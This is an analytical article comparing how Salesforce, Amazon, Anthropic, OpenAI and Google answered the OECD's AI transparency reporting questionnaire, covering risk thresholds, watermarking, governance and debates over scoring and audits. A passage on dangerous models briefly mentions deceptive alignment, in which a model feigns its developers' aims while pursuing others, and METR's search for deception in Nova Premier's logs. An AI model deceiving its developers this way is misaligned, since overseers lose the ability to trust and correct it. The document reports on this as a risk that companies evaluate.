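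Salesforce describes no watermark that would let the public recognise its AI's output, and does not mention Content Credentials or C2PA. It gives watermarks as an example when explaining its principle of honesty, but the only watermarking it says it uses is a security measure against theft of its intellectual property, which also helps it detect content for monitoring. When asked about research on provenance, it cites studies of what customers expect from watermarking and its membership of the Data Provenance Initiative, which mainly studies where training data comes from rather than how to recognise a model's output.

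### The second impact report and the second filing

In May 2026, Salesforce published its second impact report. *Trust in the Era of Agents*, Salesforce's summary of the highlights, states that the company reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 AI capabilities for customers in its 2026 financial year, all before deployment. That is about twelve reviews a week. Since the process ranks products by risk, many probably got a fairly light check. The summary does not give the number of reviews that changed a product or stopped a launch, which would be more informative about the process than the total.

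Agentforce, Slack AI and the company's AI platform also gained certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certification adds an outside check that the 2025 filing lacked, but it does not establish that a particular agent gives safe or accurate answers.

In 2025, Salesforce told the OECD that customers could not use its generative AI for professional advice. The 2026 summary says that they may not use it to give people individual medical, legal or financial advice without review and approval by a qualified professional. Salesforce may have loosened the rule or just described it more fully. The 2026 wording would let a clinic use AI to draft medical advice that a qualified professional then reviews and approves, which the 2025 wording ruled out.

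Salesforce then filed again, using the version 2.0 questionnaire it had helped to shape. The OECD lists 2 October 2026 as the publication date for the new report and 30 others, so that is probably when the OECD released them as a group rather than when Salesforce finished its answers.

The revised form covers several points that Salesforce left open in 2025. The OECD now separates internal red teaming from red teaming by independent outsiders, which should prevent a repeat of the contradiction about where testing happens. It also asks who has the authority to deploy a system, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place first. Companies with no formal threshold for unreasonable risk can describe how they make the decision instead. They can also report whether they assess the risks of several agents interacting and how they monitor those interactions.

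## How the two reports compare with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Bogen and colleagues found that enterprise technology companies, which sell to other businesses, gave the OECD detailed, technical accounts of how they test and govern AI. They found that developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) took one of two approaches. Some wrote at length about governance but relied on policies they had published elsewhere and were vague about how these work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that mostly referred the reader to links.

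Bogen and colleagues name no firms in this passage, so the contrast needs checking against the reports. The three frontier labs all filed in April 2025, under the same standard title as Amazon and Salesforce: Anthropic (2025), maker of the Claude models; OpenAI (2025), maker of ChatGPT; and Google (2025), maker of Gemini. Anthropic clearly gave the short answers with links, and Salesforce fits the enterprise description fairly well. Amazon fits parts of both descriptions. It sells Nova to businesses, but it also develops foundation models and relies on its own published safety framework in twelve of its answers.

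### Definitions of risk and marks on content

The table sets out how the five companies answered the OECD's opening question, on defining risk, and its question on identifying AI-made content.

| Company | How it defines risk | How it marks AI-made content |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its Nova models | Hidden watermarks in images, video and speech; Content Credentials on images |
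| Salesforce | Foreseeable harm from customers' use, plus a list of banned uses | Disclaimers, and an audit trail for the customer's administrators |
| Anthropic | A reference to its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its own website | A reference to the same site |
| OpenAI | Capability levels called "High" and "Critical", plus a company-wide system for rating risks | Content Credentials on images and video; hidden watermarks in audio from its Voice Engine; visible watermarks on Sora video |
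| Google | A catalogue of risks, plus "Critical Capability Levels" | SynthID, its hidden watermark, for images, audio, video and text; work on Content Credentials |

Amazon's answer on marking AI-generated content closely resembles OpenAI's. Both companies have models that generate images, video and speech, and both sit on the steering committee of C2PA, as Google does. Salesforce and Anthropic deal mainly in text, and neither describes a watermark for text in its answer.

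Google is the only one of the five companies that marks AI-generated text. SynthID can identify text from the Gemini app and website, and Google has released the text version as open-source software for other developers. Amazon and Salesforce so had at least one tool available for marking text when they filed, though it may not have suited them, since Google calls such techniques "nascent and case-specific". None of the five companies says in its answer how often its marks survive editing or how often detection fails.

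### Dangerous models and harmful uses

Amazon agrees with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on which risks to worry about. Its thresholds closely resemble those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which also tie safeguards to what a model can do.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability, and before further developing one with "Critical" capability. In its answer, Amazon promises safeguards only before deployment. The difference could matter, because someone could steal a dangerous model or misuse it inside the company before its release.

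Google has one set of levels for misuse and another for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. Amazon has no threshold for deception, although METR looked for signs of it in Nova Premier's logs. Google also runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold meant to flag a model that may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. It tries to give the model extra tools during testing so that the results reflect what people could later build with it.

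Anthropic has a comparable policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but does not explain in its filing what the policy requires.

Amazon's definition of risk is narrower in one respect than those of OpenAI and Google, which include more ordinary harms alongside dangerous capabilities. OpenAI lists privacy, bias, misleading output and unclear responsibilities when other companies build on its models. Google's list covers safety, privacy, security, transparency and accountability, and it tests finished applications as well as models. In its answer on how it defines risk, Amazon mentions only its capability thresholds, and it deals with fairness and privacy elsewhere. Salesforce covers harm in use but describes no test for dangerous capabilities.

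OpenAI also comes closest to answering the question about "unreasonable risks". It rates each risk by likelihood and impact, then classes it as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable. An unacceptable risk calls for redesign, escalation or avoidance. But OpenAI does not publish the cut-offs, and its categories include damage to its own reputation, so an outsider can't tell how much danger to the public it would tolerate.

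The simplest explanation for the split is that the companies control different things. A company that makes a model can test the model's abilities before anyone buys access, whereas Salesforce's customers bring their own data and instructions. Salesforce gives roughly this reason for its own approach, but applying it to the other four companies is an inference. Selling cloud services explains much less, since Google sells them too and defines risk much as OpenAI does.

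### What the maker does and what the customer must do

Salesforce requires its customers to tell people when they are dealing with AI. OpenAI's usage policies similarly require developers who build on its models to ensure that chatbots disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Salesforce mentions no such exception.

The other companies put less of this duty on their customers, at least in their answers. Anthropic reminds people at sign-up and during conversations that Claude is an AI that can make mistakes. It gives outside developers documentation on good practice but mentions no obligation to follow it. Google uses notices, disclaimers and FAQ pages in its own products. Amazon refers to its watermarks and mentions no duty on the customer.

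A contractual duty is more useful if the company looks for breaches, and OpenAI gives a fuller account of doing so than Salesforce. OpenAI uses automated systems to find harmful content, has human reviewers and investigators, and publishes reports on covert influence operations it has disrupted. Salesforce describes reviewing incidents that people report. Amazon falls between the two. It says that AWS teams use automated and human monitoring, as well as outside reports, to find abuse on its cloud and block the people responsible.

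Privacy promises may account for part of this difference. Amazon and Salesforce both assure business customers that they do not share prompts and outputs with third parties, and a supplier that looks at less of its customers' traffic will probably notice less misuse. Neither company makes this connection, so it is only an inference.

The answers on copyright are a better test of the claim about cloud companies. Amazon writes mainly for its customers, whom it promises to protect against claims. OpenAI and Google write about the people whose work might end up in the training data. Both let website owners opt out through robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. OpenAI also describes three further steps:

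- It filters out sites that it has identified as hosting pirated material.
- It removes duplicate texts, which makes the model less likely to memorise them.
- It trains its models to refuse requests to recite copyrighted work.

Amazon's cloud business did not force it to write its answer for corporate buyers, who worry about being sued. Google has the same kind of buyers and still answered the question about rights holders.

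On governance, Salesforce's report is closer to OpenAI's and Google's than Amazon's is. Google names the Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, its AI research division, and says the council's decisions inform releases. OpenAI names its board's safety committee and a Deployment Safety Board, set up with Microsoft, that reviews some launches. Salesforce lists its committees and how often they meet. Amazon names a central team but no senior body.

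Google and Salesforce also both give a weak answer when asked whether they report AI incidents publicly. They cite websites that show whether a service is running, perhaps because they sell online services. Google adds a link to a blog post about a particular incident, which is closer to what the OECD asked.

### Why page counts mislead

In an appendix, Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's report at 10 pages, Amazon's at 23, Google's at 28, OpenAI's at 30 and Salesforce's at 34. Microsoft's was the longest of all, at 60 pages.

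Anthropic mentions its Transparency Hub in 36 of its 39 answers, and 33 of those do little more than refer the reader to a page. Some of these references are odd. For example, when asked about AI projects that support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, Anthropic cites a section on Constitutional AI, its method for training models to follow written principles.

Anthropic's short report is more informative than Amazon's about compulsory training. Anthropic states that all staff take security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards, and that they all learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy during their induction. Amazon writes more about training but never says which courses are compulsory.

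The page counts also include a lot of padding. The PDF of Google's report opens with a page containing only the company's name, dates and links. It reprints every question in full, and one page on technical standards ends with ten web addresses. Google mentions the same "first-of-its-kind" agreement on sharing information with other AI companies at least four times. Amazon describes its fairness programme and the 283 publications twice. OpenAI answers a question about its collaborations on safety research by referring to its answer on watermarks, which barely covers the subject.

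Another problem is that some links replace an answer instead of adding detail to it. Bogen and colleagues make this distinction and report that about a third of the organisations used links extensively. Most of Anthropic's links replace the answer. Amazon uses both kinds. Its answer on information security is nearly empty without the linked framework, while its answer on watermarks can be understood without following any links. OpenAI, Google and Salesforce mostly answer in the text and link to more detail.

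Linking to its own web pages lets a company that answers several similar questionnaires keep one set of pages up to date instead of rewriting the same material, and those pages may contain far more than a 30-page report. But the company can change its website after filing. A reader who returns a year later may be unable to tell what the company claimed when it filed, which defeats much of the purpose of a yearly report. Bogen and colleagues recommend answering within the form, even if that means copying text from elsewhere.

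### Three outside studies

The OECD's analysis offers some evidence that disclosure differs by type of customer. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis by Perset and Fialho Esposito, reports that consumer-facing companies publish documents about their models, while companies that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. Salesforce fits this pattern, with its long acceptable use policy and few model cards.

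Amazon is an exception. It sells Nova largely to businesses and publishes a service card for each model. The OECD's analysis of 20 reports predates Amazon's report, so it could not account for this. The analysis also found that organisations that develop highly capable models set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and this finding fits Amazon better.

The best evidence on motives comes from interviews by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), reported in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*. They spoke to people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to file, including Salesforce, OpenAI and Google. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon took part. Most interviewees had written their company's answers. The researchers held the interviews online in April and May 2025, spending 30 to 45 minutes with each company. In June, they discussed their findings with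 most of the interviewees, along with Japanese officials and academics.

Ema and colleagues found that companies wrote for different readers. Some wanted to impress governments or international bodies, and others wrote for the general public. Companies that sell to businesses often wrote for clients choosing a supplier, so their reports tended to be more technical. These companies were also less used to explaining themselves to the public, because they normally give such documents to customers.

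This supports the idea that a company's business shapes its report. Salesforce has said the same about itself, writing in *Building a responsible AI future*, an article on the OECD's site, that enterprise customers require trust and responsibility when they adopt AI. But Ema and colleagues kept the interviews anonymous, so readers can't match motives to particular companies. Seven of the 11 companies were Japanese, and some interviews included several companies, which may have made people less frank.

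Bogen and colleagues drew on the widest range of evidence. They read 24 reports, including Amazon's, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed, used or observed the framework. Researchers were the largest group in the survey. About half of respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail, so the survey is better evidence of what people want from such reports than of how they use them.

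Their most important finding is that even the more detailed answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates, that would show whether the tests had worked.

OpenAI writes in its report that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, examined GPT-4o before launch. This shows that OpenAI made an effort, but the report doesn't include what the testers found. Those findings are in the system card, a separate OpenAI document on the model's abilities and safety tests. Salesforce includes some results in its report, but without the details needed to interpret them.

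Bogen and colleagues blame part of this on the OECD's questions, many of which ask only whether an organisation does something.

### The dispute over comparing and checking reports

Of the five companies, Salesforce has made the strongest public case for the framework. In July 2026, Paula Goldman, who leads its Office of Ethical and Humane Use, argued that public reports move companies from "trust me" to "show me". Salesforce expects three benefits. Regulators and companies could compare practices from a common starting point. A supplier could describe its safeguards once, instead of in different documents for each country. And companies would compete to be more responsible, because everyone could see what the others were doing.

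The second benefit is the most convincing, especially for a company with customers in many countries, but it depends on governments accepting the reports. The phrase "show me" overstates what readers get, because Salesforce's own filing mostly describes what the company does, and readers cannot inspect the reviews behind it. Publication gives customers and journalists a dated statement that they can later use to hold the company to account. This only works if they read the reports, and several of the people whom Ema and colleagues interviewed said that few outsiders understood the framework.

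Competition also requires some way of telling good practice from bad, and many filers resist scoring, the most obvious one. When Ema and colleagues presented sample criteria and a ranking at the June meeting, some participants objected strongly because they feared that simple scores would discourage companies from taking part. The researchers came to share the concern and cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming for it. A company might add whatever earned points to its report without changing its practices.

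OECD adds that ranking could penalise honesty. This is a serious objection, because Salesforce published an unresolved problem with its sales agent, and a crude scoring system could rank it below a company that did not disclose a worse problem.

Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist closer comparison because it would expose their weaknesses. But companies with better practices gain little from reporting if outsiders can't see that their practices are better.

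Checking facts does not require a ranking, though. Bogen and colleagues want companies to state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did the work, when, and what they found. Ema and colleagues agree that accuracy matters but would leave audits to separate schemes. The first proposal seems better for readers, because it would show them which claims no outsider has checked. It would also cost little, since companies could begin with audits they already commission. For example, Google already reports that its cloud business, the Gemini app and its office software hold ISO 42001 certification.

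The contrast between the five companies' 2025 reports may not hold for the labs' filings under version 2.0. The new tick boxes leave companies less room to answer with links alone, so the reports should differ less in form. The difference between Salesforce and the model makers will probably last longer, because the questions now vary by role.
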